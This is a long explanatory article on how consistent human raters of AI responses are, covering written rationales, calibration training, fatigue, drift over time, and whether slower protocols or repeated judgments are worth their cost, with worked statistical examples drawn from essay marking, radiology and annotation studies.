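By this model, a keen reader of poetry who has never had to discuss it would judge worse if she had to explain her choices, while a new rater who has just studied a list of criteria would judge better. The photograph experiments fit the model only partly, because the students could name the defects from the start, yet explaining seemed to help them only after some practice.

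### When to ask, and what to ask for

Raters can write a reason before or after they choose. Leisti and Häkkinen found no difference between students who explained while choosing and students who explained just after. Both groups knew they would have to explain, so both could have looked for reasons while choosing. In *Accounting and convincing*, people who knew they would have to explain their choice of a candidate used more information than people who didn't. Hoffmann's participants, by contrast, learned only after making an estimate that they had to justify it. Expecting to explain a judgment may therefore matter more than whether the explanation comes before or after it.

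Raters can't quote what a response leaves out. If a response about a medicine omits a dangerous interaction with alcohol, no sentence in it shows the fault. A protocol that accepts only excerpts could therefore lead raters to penalise errors more heavily than omissions. It might also favour longer responses, which contain more sentences to quote. McDonnell and colleagues' fixed phrase is one way to address this, and a short box for describing what is missing would be another.

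Free text lets raters give any reason, but it is harder to check than an excerpt. A program can confirm that an excerpt appears in the response, whereas a person has to read a written explanation to see whether it makes sense. The argument that inventing a reason takes as much effort as judging honestly has also weakened since 2016, because a rater can now paste both responses into a chatbot and get a plausible explanation for either choice within seconds. Requiring an excerpt doesn't fully prevent this, since a chatbot can pick one too.

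Highlighting falls between the two, but mixed results from translators who marked errors before choosing suggest that it doesn't always help, even for professionals.

Leisti adds that people sometimes have only a feeling of preference, and should be free to decide without giving a specific reason. An option such as "I prefer it but can't say why" would let raters of AI responses do this. Raters could also use it to avoid effort, as they could with a tie option, so a developer would need to monitor how often each rater chooses it.

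### How raters read AI responses

PreferRead, a dataset of human judgments of AI responses, shows what raters do before they give a reason. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They recruited 300 people to compare ten pairs of responses each, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. The text was blurry until a rater moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record what each rater read and in what order. After choosing the more helpful response, raters picked a reason from a list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other.

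People re-read something in 54% of comparisons. They re-read the response they eventually chose 38.4% of the time and the one they rejected 25.4% of the time. When they re-read anything, they finished with the response they chose 74.0% of the time. The researchers interpret this as a final check. If so, many raters already look for support, mainly for the response they choose, before anyone asks for a rationale, and the rationale might simply record what they find.

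Raters moved back and forth between the two responses in 17.7% of comparisons, and this was more common among those who disagreed with each other. Re-reading was more common among those who agreed. Raters who disagreed also read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word instead of 315. Extra time on a pair may therefore indicate indecision rather than care, so a developer shouldn't assume that a rationale works just because it slows raters down. These are only correlations, however, and difficult pairs could cause both the hesitation and the disagreement.

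Raters often decided before they reached the end of a response, and they skipped more words towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. Requiring a rationale with one supporting excerpt wouldn't necessarily change this, because a rater can quote the opening paragraph. Asking for the best evidence against the chosen response might, because the rater would have to look at its weaknesses and the other response's strengths. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of the responses.

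PreferRead can't show whether giving a reason makes raters more consistent, because every rater gave one and none judged the same pair twice. Agreement between raters was low (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.25), so picking a reason from a list doesn't guarantee agreement. The study found only weak evidence that the reasons raters gave were related to whether they agreed (p = 0.055).

A direct test would have each rater compare some pairs with an excerpt and others without, in random order, and judge all the pairs again two weeks later. Evidence from other fields suggests that rationales could make raters more consistent on factual prompts and less consistent on matters of taste, so the test should include both.

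## Do training and calibration sessions make raters steadier?

Even with rubrics and rationales, raters work alone, so two raters can interpret the same instruction differently for months without finding out. In a calibration session, raters judge the same sample items and compare their answers with a standard.

Suppose four raters are about to compare AI summaries of rental contracts. Their session might go like this:

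1. Each rater judges ten pairs alone, so that nobody copies a confident colleague. In one pair, Response A covers the whole contract, while Response B is half as long but omits the notice period.
2. The trainer reveals the reference answers, which experts agreed on beforehand. For this pair the answer is A, but one rater chose B.
3. The raters discuss the mismatch. The rater who chose B had noticed the omission but thought the instruction to prefer concise summaries outweighed it.
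4. The trainer rewrites the instruction. A shorter summary is now better only if it keeps every term that could cost the tenant money.
5. The raters judge ten new pairs, because reusing the old ones would partly test their memory.

*Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency* (Sundqvist, Sandlund and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar routine for Swedish teachers who grade pupils' spoken English. The teachers graded a recording alone, opened an envelope with the official grades and comments, and discussed the differences in groups of three or four. They also told each other whether their earlier grades had been strict or lenient. Some programmes also ask raters to help rewrite the criteria, which these teachers did not do. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites a 2012 study by Harsch and Martin in which agreement between raters rose after novices' comments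 led to a revised scale.

### Stricter, steadier or more like the trainer

A session can change scores in several ways, and only some of them make a rater more consistent. Suppose two raters each score the same response twice, and the trainer thinks it deserves a 5:

| | Rater 1's two scores | Rater 2's two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 |
| Equally strict, but no steadier | 2 and 4 | 4 and 2 |
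| Steadier, but not equally strict | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| Both adopt the trainer's view | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

A developer who only checks scores against the trainer's would count the third row as a failure, although both raters have become perfectly consistent.

A rater's strictness mostly cancels out when she compares two responses. Training that only makes raters equally strict would therefore do little to improve pairwise comparisons, but training that makes each rater steadier could help a lot.

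### Studies of essay and speech marking

*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) is the best-known study to separate strictness from steadiness. Eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters marked essays from a UCLA English placement test before and after training. The essays came from a pool of 60, and the raters scored them on content, rhetorical control and language. Before training, the inexperienced raters were stricter and less consistent than the experienced ones. Afterwards, the two groups were more alike and most raters had become more consistent, but significant differences in strictness remained.

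Like Park and Yan, Cushing Weigle measured consistency by how well each rater's scores fit a statistical model's predictions, not with a repeat test. The usual summary of that fit is called infit:

infit = sum of (actual score − predicted score)² / sum of the variances the model expects

Suppose the model predicts that a rater will give three essays 2, 3 and 4, with an expected variance of 0.5 each. If she gives them 2, 4 and 4, she is off by one point on one essay, and her infit is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. If she gives them 3, 2 and 4, she is off by one point on two essays, and her infit is 2 / 1.5, or 1.33. A value near 1 means she varies about as much as the model expects, and a much higher value means she is erratic. Strictness alone doesn't raise infit, because the model lowers its predictions for a strict rater.

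Unusual opinions also worsen a rater's infit, so training might improve it by bringing her opinions closer to the group's, even if she would contradict herself just as often on a repeat test. All 16 of Cushing Weigle's raters received the training, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Eckes cites several other studies in which differences in strictness survived training, and one in which they persisted for three years. Coniam and Papargyris (2021), in *Examiner quality and consistency across LanguageCert writing tests*, report an argument by Webb and colleagues (1990) that differences in strictness are a lesser problem than inconsistency. If an examiner always marks half a point low, a statistician can add the half point back, but that correction doesn't work for an examiner who is half a point low on one essay and half a point high on the next.

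A later study found almost the opposite pattern. Davis (2016), in *The influence of training and experience on rater performance*, had 20 experienced English teachers score recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking test, 100 before training and 100 in each of three sessions afterwards. The teachers' self-consistency was already at the level of a working test before training. Training instead improved their agreement with each other and with the reference scores. Their strictness changed little, according to Davis's dissertation.

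The teachers may have had less to gain from training than Cushing Weigle's novices. They also had scored example answers in the session before training, though no rubric, as Davis explains in a summary of the project, *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment* (2014). Hearing those examples may have been enough to keep their scoring steady.

The training then added the rubric, explanations of the example scores, and practice with feedback after each score. The more proficient raters went back to the examples more often and took longer to decide. That doesn't prove the examples helped, since conscientious people may do both and also rate better. Still, an AI developer could easily keep a few scored responses on screen. This would probably help more with scoring than with comparison, where the other response is already a reference point.

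### What happened after the teachers' discussions

Sundqvist and colleagues' results show how easily a change in the statistics can be misread. Eleven teachers graded ten pupils in June, had a day of training in August and graded ten pupils in September, including two from June. Agreement between teachers on the overall grade rose from 0.58 to 0.83, on an intraclass correlation where 1 is perfect. But according to the model, the teachers had also moved further apart in strictness.

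On the six-grade scale, the strictest and most lenient teachers' average scores were 1.35 grades apart in both June and September. The model measures strictness in units that depend on how predictable the scoring is, so the same gap in grades equals more units when scoring is more predictable. This could explain much of the apparent increase in the differences between teachers.

Part of the rise in agreement probably came from the choice of pupils. Going by the official grades, the variance in ability was about 40% higher among the September pupils than among the June pupils. Teachers can agree on an order more easily when the differences between pupils are larger. If the teachers' errors had stayed the same size, the wider spread alone would have raised agreement from 0.58 to about 0.66. The rest of the rise may reflect the training, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

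There is less evidence that individual teachers became steadier. Three had an infit above the researchers' limit of 1.2 before training, and two did afterwards. One teacher improved from 1.44 to 0.96, while another went from 0.54 to 1.51. Average infit hardly changed, but it would stay near 1 even if every teacher became steadier, because the researchers fit the model separately to each session.

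### Feedback without a meeting

A randomised experiment gives better evidence that training can affect self-consistency. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, assigned 93 novice raters to receive individual feedback on their scoring once, twice or not at all. Raters in both feedback groups differed less in strictness than those in the group without feedback. Feedback also reduced misfit, which infit detects, and raters who received feedback twice had less misfit than those who received it once.

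Written feedback costs less than a meeting, and group discussion may not add much. Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 essay raters to self-paced training or to a longer, more expensive collaborative version. The groups then scored the same 50 essays and matched the experts' scores about equally well. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether discussion affects how often raters contradict themselves.

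Training can also be very short. In *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*, Attali (2016) gave 48 crowd workers 20 practice essays and showed them the correct score after each one. The training took 32 minutes on average. Eighteen workers passed, and 14 of them then scored 100 more essays, which 16 experienced raters had also scored.

The new raters were more alike in strictness than the experts, but their scores were noisier. Differences in strictness accounted for 5% of the variation in their scores, compared with 10% for the experts. Another 34% was explained by neither strictness nor essay quality, compared with 27% for the experts. This unexplained variation includes both opinions about particular essays and inconsistency, which the study couldn't separate. Half an hour of feedback may therefore teach people where the boundaries between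 scores lie without making them as steady as experts. The new raters' scores also depended less on essay length than the experts' did, which is encouraging for AI developers who worry about length bias.

Much of the benefit may have come from dropping the workers who failed. Even among the 14 who stayed, those who did better during practice were more accurate later (correlation 0.73). Screening also took the 48 workers about 26 hours in total, or nearly an hour and a half for each person who passed.

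Wendler, Leusner and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback*, report that raters say immediate, specific feedback is most useful, and that newer raters want it more often. Raters' opinions don't prove that feedback works, and Attali notes that studies of individual feedback over longer periods, including one by Knoch in 2011, had mixed results.

### How long does the effect last?

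The effects of training seem to last over a few weeks. Davis's teachers scored for about three weeks in all, and their agreement with the reference scores kept rising after the training, although extra experience had little other effect. Huang and Chen's results are harder to interpret. Raters who received feedback twice still differed less in strictness, while those who received it once still showed less misfit. If more feedback simply made the effects last longer, the group with two rounds should have done better on both.

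Lumley and McNamara (1995) compared three sets of scores from a spoken English test over 20 months and found significant changes in raters' strictness. They concluded that the results of training may not last. Such changes would matter to a developer who pools scores collected months apart, but they are weak evidence of whether a rater would contradict herself when comparing two responses.

None of this research establishes how often raters of AI responses need retraining. Attali reports that large essay-marking programmes typically make raters pass a short calibration test before every shift, then monitor them while they work by mixing in essays with known scores. Knoch, Fairbairn and Huisman, in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Training Aptis Raters Online*, judged online training good enough for new raters of an English test but recommended continued monitoring.

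A developer could use the same kind of monitoring to decide when to retrain raters, but a single short test is too noisy. Suppose a rater normally matches 80% of reference answers, and the developer retrains anyone who matches six or fewer out of ten. About 12% of the time, she would fail even though her accuracy hadn't changed. If the developer pooled four tests and kept the 60% cutoff, she would fail less than 1% of the time. A drop in accuracy during one long shift probably means she is tired and needs a break more than retraining.

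### Onboarding raters of AI responses

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and monitored how often the raters' choices matched their own. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while two researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors, partly by testing how well their judgments matched the researchers'. It then trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Pairs of these contractors preferred the same response about 73% of the time, compared with about 77% in a separate group that had not taken the screening test. The groups may have differed in other ways, but this comparison provides no evidence that screening raised agreement between raters.

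Later papers often report how long training took but not what it achieved. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students trained for an hour, and the people who scored Korean responses for *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* trained for half an hour. Both studies still found plenty of disagreement between raters, and neither included an untrained group for comparison. None of these projects reported repeat agreement before and after training, so we don't know whether training makes raters of AI responses steadier.

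Scores on reference items alone can't show whether training makes raters steadier. A rater who matches 70% of reference answers might have settled opinions that differ from the trainer's on the other 30%, so her repeat agreement would be 100%. Or she might have a 70% chance of matching on every item each time she sees it, so her repeat agreement would be 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. The developer would need to show her some items twice to tell the difference.

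If a rater judges a pair before training and again afterwards, a different answer may mean that she learned something. A fair test would have raters judge one set of pairs twice before training and a different set twice afterwards, and do the same with a group that receives no training. A developer would need about 470 repeats in each period, before allowing for the comparison group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in repeat agreement from 70% to 78%.

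The sessions take less time than such a test. A two-hour session with four raters and a trainer uses ten hours of paid time, plus preparation. If a comparison takes three minutes, the raters could have made 160 judgments in their eight hours. Self-paced practice with feedback saves most of the trainer's time and lets raters start whenever they join. But the trainer would miss discussions like the one about concise summaries, which can show that the instruction, not the rater, was at fault.

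### When raters learn the trainer's taste

Some differences between raters are worth removing because they reflect prejudice rather than legitimate differences in taste. A speaking test, for example, is more valid when prejudice against an accent doesn't affect the scores. *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* examined how much untrained listeners' backgrounds and social attitudes influenced their scores for non-native speakers of English. Brief online training reduced that influence, at least in the short run.

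When raters choose between two good AI responses, training can make them more consistent but less representative of users. Suppose 60% of users prefer a friendly reply and 40% prefer a formal one, and untrained raters split the same way. A trainer who likes the friendly style then teaches that it is correct, and 95% of raters start choosing it. Both within-rater consistency and between-rater agreement would rise. But in the standard reward formula, the difference in reward that fits the choices is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share who choose the friendly reply, so it would grow from 0.41 to 2.94. The reward model would learn a preference about seven times as strong as the one users have, and no repeat test would reveal the problem.

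Teaching raters what good scores should look like can also make them less accurate. Bernardin and Pence (1980) found this when they trained raters of people's performance to avoid common errors, such as being too lenient. The raters seem to have learned to give lower and more varied scores whether or not the performances deserved them.

Developers can limit the damage by choosing the reference items carefully. A trainer can defend a reference answer about a factual error, a missed instruction or the meaning of an answer option. If the experts preparing the session disagree about a pair because of tone or humour, the trainer can present it as one on which raters may differ and leave it out of the pass mark.

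## How does a long session affect consistency?

A rater who judges consistently right after a calibration session may be less consistent three hours later. She may get tired or bored, improve with practice, or become stricter. The response she has just read may also affect how she judges the next one.

Tiredness and boredom lower a rater's repeat agreement if they make her skim and guess. Boredom can also raise it if she falls into a habit, such as always picking the longer response. Practice should make her more consistent, though Davis found that once teachers had finished their training, further experience did little to improve their consistency.

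A shifting standard mainly moves the average score. Suppose a rater thinks a response is worth 3.6 when she is fresh, but becomes half a point stricter over each session. She gives it a 4 at the start of a session and a 3 at the end. If she rates it again at the same point in another session, she gives the same score, so the change shows up only if she rates it at a different point. Like other differences in strictness, the shift mostly cancels out in a pairwise comparison.

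The influence of the previous item makes a rater less consistent but hardly changes her average over the session. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater noticed giving texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. Suppose a rater adds half a point after a poor response and subtracts half a point after a good one. She then gives a response worth 3.6 either a 4 or a 3. If good and poor responses are equally likely to come before it, she repeats her score only half the time.

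### Comparing early judgments with late ones

Suppose raters match 80% of reference answers in their first hour and 70% in their third. Fatigue may have caused the drop, but if short factual prompts come first and long essays last, the harder material could explain all of it.

Hospital records have the same weakness. Radiology Business' *Hungry judge effect* describes over 35,000 readings of prostate scans by 26 radiologists, who gave malignant scores slightly more often later in the day. Nobody randomised the order, so the later scans may have been more suspicious. Even if the time of day did affect the radiologists, giving more malignant scores doesn't show that they contradicted themselves more.

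Reversing the order for some raters helps separate the two explanations. In *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks* (Mahshanian and Shahnazari, 2020), four experienced teachers marked 28 English essays in a three-hour session, with two of the teachers working in reverse order. The teachers gave significantly higher scores to the last 12 essays they marked than to the first 16, and the last four got the highest scores. They also wrote the most comments on the first four essays and the fewest on the last four. The study shows that the teachers became less strict, but it can't show whether each teacher became less consistent, because no teacher marked an essay twice. A developer who asks for rationales might still expect less detailed ones late in a session.

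A much larger trial found no decline. Imaging Technology News (2016) reports that 360 readers examined breast scans from about 1.2 million women, with two readers for each batch. The two readers worked through a batch in the same order in half of the trial and in opposite orders in the other half. CancerNetwork reports that accuracy didn't fall towards the end of a session, or between the first session of the day and later ones. However, the median batch had only 35 cases, the readers were specialists looking for one disease, and the trial measured accuracy rather than repeat agreement.

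In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two researchers label uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. One researcher found 5.6% of uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because the order was random, the change between batches affected papers from different sources alike. Random order protects comparisons between AI models in the same way. AI developers can also give each rater a different random order, so that the same pairs don't always reach tired people.

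In that study, each researcher also rated 80 hidden repeats. The researcher whose standard seemed to shift gave the same label on 67 of them, and the other, whose rate of annoyance barely changed between batches, did so on 61. A steady average is therefore poor evidence that a rater is consistent.

### Shift length and breaks

The most relevant experiment on working hours comes from language testing. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters scoring spoken answers from the TOEFL English test on four schedules, which differed in total scoring time per day and in how long raters worked without a break. They scored about 14,000 answers, of which 5,446 already had an agreed "true" score.

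Raters who worked shorter shifts or sessions were generally more productive, accurate and consistent. The best schedule for both accuracy and consistency was a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions. This improved on scoring that was already accurate overall.

The result supports two-hour sessions over the alternatives tested, but it doesn't establish how much consistency raters lose with each extra hour. Each rater scored about 76 answers that had true scores, or 13 an hour over a six-hour shift, which is too few to plot one person's decline. Accuracy is also only indirect evidence of whether a rater would give the same answer the same score twice. A long AI response may tire a rater sooner than a short recording would.

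Huang (2023), in *Modeling Rating Order Effects Under Item Response Theory Models for Rater-Mediated Assessments*, reports that most of Ling's raters described low confidence and lapses in concentration later in a session. Huang proposes two statistical models of what might follow. In both, a rater's strictness stays at a fixed level, δ, until a change point. After that:

- Steady drift: strictness = δ + γ × (items since the change point)
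- Random variation: strictness = δ + a new random amount for each item

Suppose a rater scores 100 answers. Her strictness is δ = 1 for the first 70, then rises by γ = 0.02 with each answer, from 1.02 on the 71st to 1.60 on the last. A statistician can correct for this steady drift, as for constant strictness, but not for random variation, which lowers repeat agreement.

Short, simple tasks may not tire people enough to make their ratings less consistent. In *Rater Reliability and Judgmental Demoralization*, 120 students rated how much they liked 30, 45 or 60 foods, and neither the length of the list nor a food's position affected reliability. Mahshanian and Shahnazari point out that the rating task took only 20 minutes. They also describe a 2011 study by Drave in which three essay markers worked for four hours and reported fatigue, but their scores showed no sign of it.

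The evidence on breaks is mostly about whether workers stay, rather than how consistently they judge. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues tested very short breaks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowd work site. The breaks made people significantly more likely to continue when batches lasted for hours, and seemed to make them more engaged. If breaks keep tired workers who would otherwise have left, the average judgment could get worse. Varying the task might also relieve boredom, though raters may lose time adjusting to each new set of instructions.

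Shorter shifts may also make raters less accurate. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* found that people who scored test answers in the evening were slightly less accurate than those who scored during the day. The study suggests that the shorter evening shifts gave raters less uninterrupted practice. But some evening raters already had another job, so tiredness may explain the difference instead.

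### Drift over days and weeks

*Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguishes drift within a scoring session from differences between sessions. Limiting session length addresses only drift within a session, but retraining may help with differences between sessions.

Studies of exam marking suggest that examiners' average strictness often changes little over longer periods. *Marking consistency over time* found that strictness was reasonably steady, although senior staff believed accuracy fell as deadlines approached. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* estimated that drift in scoring changed students' final scores by less than one point, on scales spanning 432 to 582 points.

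Small average changes can hide larger individual ones, because one rater may become stricter while another becomes more lenient. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of an English writing exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individuals' strictness and consistency were not stable. A rater's performance at one exam was only a limited guide to their performance at the next.

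*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much sharper decline in between-rater agreement. Three students labelled the feeling expressed in tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over about ten weeks. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. The students' average runs of identical labels also lengthened, from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9.

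The researchers suspect that longer runs could mean the students had stopped thinking. But tweets in random order would also produce runs of about 1.6, given how common each label was in the final dataset, and a batch with fewer positive tweets would produce longer ones.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. This doesn't show that working at the same time makes people more reliable, because the students were closest together in the early batches, when they were also fresh from training and had fewer deadlines. If they sat together, they may also have talked. No student labelled the same tweet twice, so we can't tell whether each one became less consistent.

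### Raters of long AI responses

AI responses can take several minutes to judge. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of AI stories, each story about 450 words, on five qualities and overall preference. The median pair took 5.2 minutes, so 60 pairs would take over five hours. The students had seven days to finish.

The researchers plotted the time each student took per pair and found no sign of rushing. Four students reported no fatigue. Of the three who did, one thought it would have changed their answers and two said it might have. A steady pace is only weak evidence of consistency, though, because agreement on the Setswana tweets fell most sharply after the students' speed had levelled off. Any two readers of the AI stories chose the same one overall only 51.9% of the time, which is about the rate expected by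 chance. The readers may have had different tastes, and without repeat judgments from the same reader, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from inconsistency.

In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), raters judged AI coding answers on seven qualities while imagining themselves as a particular kind of user. They found the work difficult, and several said they sometimes skimmed long responses and used shortcuts to choose. Agreement between raters was 94% on the original prompts and 40% on longer, personalised ones. The samples were small, and raters may also have imagined the user differently, so length doesn't necessarily explain the gap.

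Researchers sometimes attribute inconsistent ratings to fatigue without testing for it. In *A Conversational Agent for Providing Personalized Preexposure Prophylaxis (PrEP) Support*, a study of an HIV-prevention chatbot, each person gave 450 ratings, and the researchers attribute much of the unexplained variation to fatigue. But the raters were neither clinicians nor potential patients, and may have been unsure about medical accuracy from the first item.

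*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports an hourly decline in "quality" when people compared AI responses. It fell by 0.08 an hour with two-way choices, 0.06 with a five-point scale and 0.03 with sliders for support and opposition. Du doesn't define quality or give the length of the sessions, and only five people used each format, so these figures are too unclear to justify a time limit.

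Most limits on session length in AI projects are therefore set by custom. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), for example, gave crowd workers 20 items and recommended spending 20 to 30 minutes on them, but the workers took 35 minutes on average. That may be a sensible workload, but the study didn't compare it with a longer or shorter one.

### Measuring a session limit

A developer can measure the decline in consistency by hiding test pairs at several points in a normal session, such as after 5, 30, 60 and 110 minutes. The developer should assign pairs to these points at random. The rater sees each pair again in a later session, after the same number of minutes, and the developer plots the rate of agreement between the two judgments against minutes worked.

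Both showings should come at the same point because a fresh judgment partly hides a tired one. Suppose repeat agreement is 75% when both judgments are fresh and 65% when both are tired. In the forced-choice model, the rater picks her favoured response with probability 0.854 when fresh and 0.774 when tired. If she judges a pair once in each state, repeat agreement is:

0.854 × 0.774 + 0.146 × 0.226 = 0.69

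The test would then show a fall of only about six points instead of ten.

The developer needs roughly 330 repeats at each point in the session to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in consistency from 75% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. If each pair gets one fresh and one tired judgment, the number rises to about 990. Detecting a true fall from 75% to 70% would take about 1,250 repeats at each point, even with matched timing. For comparison, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 75 repeats in total.

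These numbers are right only if every repeat is independent, but repeats from the same rater tend to be alike. The usual correction multiplies the number needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per rater at each point and ρ measures how alike those repeats are. If ρ is 0.05, 80 raters would need about 395 repeats at each point instead of 330, and 40 raters would need about 535. Ten raters could not supply enough however many pairs they repeated, because their answers would carry no more information than 200 independent repeats. The correction is smaller if the same raters supply repeats at every point, because lasting differences between them cancel out.

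Using the same raters throughout also keeps dropouts from distorting the plot. If people may stop whenever they like, those still working after two hours may be the ones who tire least, and the plot could look flat even though most raters had become less consistent. Start times should vary too, or the developer could mistake the effect of lunchtime for the effect of two hours' work.

If sessions are limited by time, some raters will judge far more pairs than others. At their median speeds, the fastest reader of the AI stories would finish 33 pairs in an hour and the slowest about nine. If repeat agreement falls more predictably with the number of pairs than with time, the limit should be a number of pairs.

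Raters also spend more of their time warming up when sessions are shorter. Suppose they need ten minutes at the start of each session to reread the instructions and settle in, and three minutes for each comparison. In six hours of work, three two-hour sessions would include 30 minutes of warming up and produce 110 judgments, while twelve half-hour sessions would include 120 minutes and produce 80. Raters may not need a full calibration exercise every session, since *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* found that the effect of calibrating essay raters on the first day lasted for at least three scoring days.

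The developer can then weigh lost time against lost consistency. If a judgment's value is proportional to 2r − 1, as in the earlier calculation for slight preferences, 80 judgments from half-hour sessions at 75% repeat agreement are worth as much as 110 from two-hour sessions at about 68%. Half-hour sessions would be better only if average repeat agreement in the two-hour sessions fell below about 68%.

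## When is a gain in consistency worth its cost?

Rationales, long checklists and shorter sessions all use rater time that could go towards more judgments. More judgments also reduce random error, so a slower protocol is worthwhile only if it improves the ratings more than the judgments it replaces would have.

### The break-even point

Suppose a developer can afford six minutes of rating per pair and labels each pair with the majority's choice. The six minutes could buy six quick judgments or three careful ones that take two minutes each. Let p be the chance that one judgment matches the stable majority view, meaning the response that most raters would favour if their random errors averaged out. With three judgments, the majority is right if all three match or exactly two do:

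p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each independent judgment is correct with probability p = 0.80, the majority of three is correct 89.6% of the time (0.512 + 0.384). Six judgments at p = 0.75, with 3–3 ties broken by a coin flip, are also correct 89.6% of the time. Doubling the time per judgment therefore breaks even if it raises p from 0.75 to 0.80. In the forced-choice model, this means repeat agreement would have to rise from 62.5% to 68%.

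The break-even point depends on how many judgments the developer buys. In this table, the quick protocol always has 62.5% repeat agreement, and the slow one takes twice as long.

| Quick judgments | Slow judgments | Majority is right | Repeat agreement the slow protocol needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 3 | 89.6% | 68.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 95.1% | 69.5% |
| 22 | 11 | 99.4% | 70.8% |

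Two quick judgments are no better than one, because ties are broken at random when they disagree. A developer with two minutes per pair should therefore use the slow protocol if it offers any improvement. For the same reason, a sixth quick judgment adds nothing to the first five.

*Minority Reports* (2025) sets a maximum error rate instead of a budget and finds the smallest odd number of labels that meets it. If the majority must be right at least 90% of the time, the developer needs seven quick judgments, each right 75% of the time, or five slow ones, each right 80% of the time. The quick protocol is then better, because it takes seven minutes in total and the slow one takes ten.

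A slow protocol has to improve consistency more when the developer compares two models by collecting one judgment on each of many pairs. Suppose the majority prefers Model A's response on 60% of prompts. Random errors reduce Model A's share of the judgments to 55% with the quick protocol (p = 0.75) and 56% with the slow one (p = 0.80). By Lee's formula, detecting those leads takes about 1,050 quick judgments (1,050 minutes) or 730 slow ones (1,460 minutes). The slow protocol would take as little time as the quick one only if its p reached 0.85, which corresponds to 75% repeat agreement.

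Smaller delays are much easier to justify. By the same rule, the two extra seconds that experienced workers needed to find an excerpt would be justified if repeat agreement rose from 62.5% to 63.4%. How much an extra step slows rating, proportionally, also depends on the pair. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to collect preference data and train reward models, took from ten seconds to five minutes per pair. An extra 30 seconds would quadruple the time for the quickest pairs but add only 10% to the slowest.

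These calculations assume that a more consistent rater matches the majority more often, which isn't true if her settled opinions differ from the majority's.

### Asking the same rater again

The calculations also assume that errors are independent, so that one wrong judgment doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong. Errors are usually closer to independent when six people judge once each than when one person judges six times. Suppose that on a certain pair, three quarters of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B. Asking one rater three times finds the majority view 75% of the time, the same as asking once, while a majority vote of three raters finds it 84.4% of the time.

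*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) compared averaging one person's guesses with averaging guesses from different people. It used 1.2 million guesses from visitors to Dutch casinos, who estimated how many small objects were in a large container. Many of them guessed more than once. Averaging many guesses from one person was barely more accurate than averaging one guess each from two people.

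The researchers divided the error in a guess into a bias that everyone shares, a personal bias and random noise. Averaging repeated guesses from one person reduces only the noise. The personal biases had about twice the variance of the noise. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the shared bias is left out, one guess has an error variance of about 3. Averaging many guesses from the same person can lower this only to about 2, while averaging one guess from each of two people lowers it to about 1.5.

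Face matching is more like pairwise comparison, because people look at two things and give one of two answers. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had 113 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, taking the whole test three times in one session. Single answers in the first round were 81.8% accurate. Combining one person's three answers raised accuracy to 84.0%, and combining answers from three people raised it to 88.5%.

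If errors had been fully independent, a majority of three would have been about 91% accurate. Even different people therefore seem to have shared some errors, probably because certain faces mislead almost everyone. A confident false statement in an AI response could mislead most raters in the same way, and adding more raters would not help.

In some studies, repeating a judgment helps more after a delay. The benefit of averaging two casino guesses was about 30% when people made them more than five weeks apart and 16–18% when they made them close together. But spacing the face tests a week apart gave no clear advantage. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, found that averaging a person's two answers to general knowledge questions helped whether the second answer came immediately or three weeks later.

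Repeats also become less useful as raters become more consistent. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, had people estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. After 12 practice trials with feedback, each person's estimates varied so little that averaging them gave no benefit, while averaging estimates from different people still helped. A developer who has trained raters well should therefore use spare time to have another rater judge a response rather than have the same rater judge it again.

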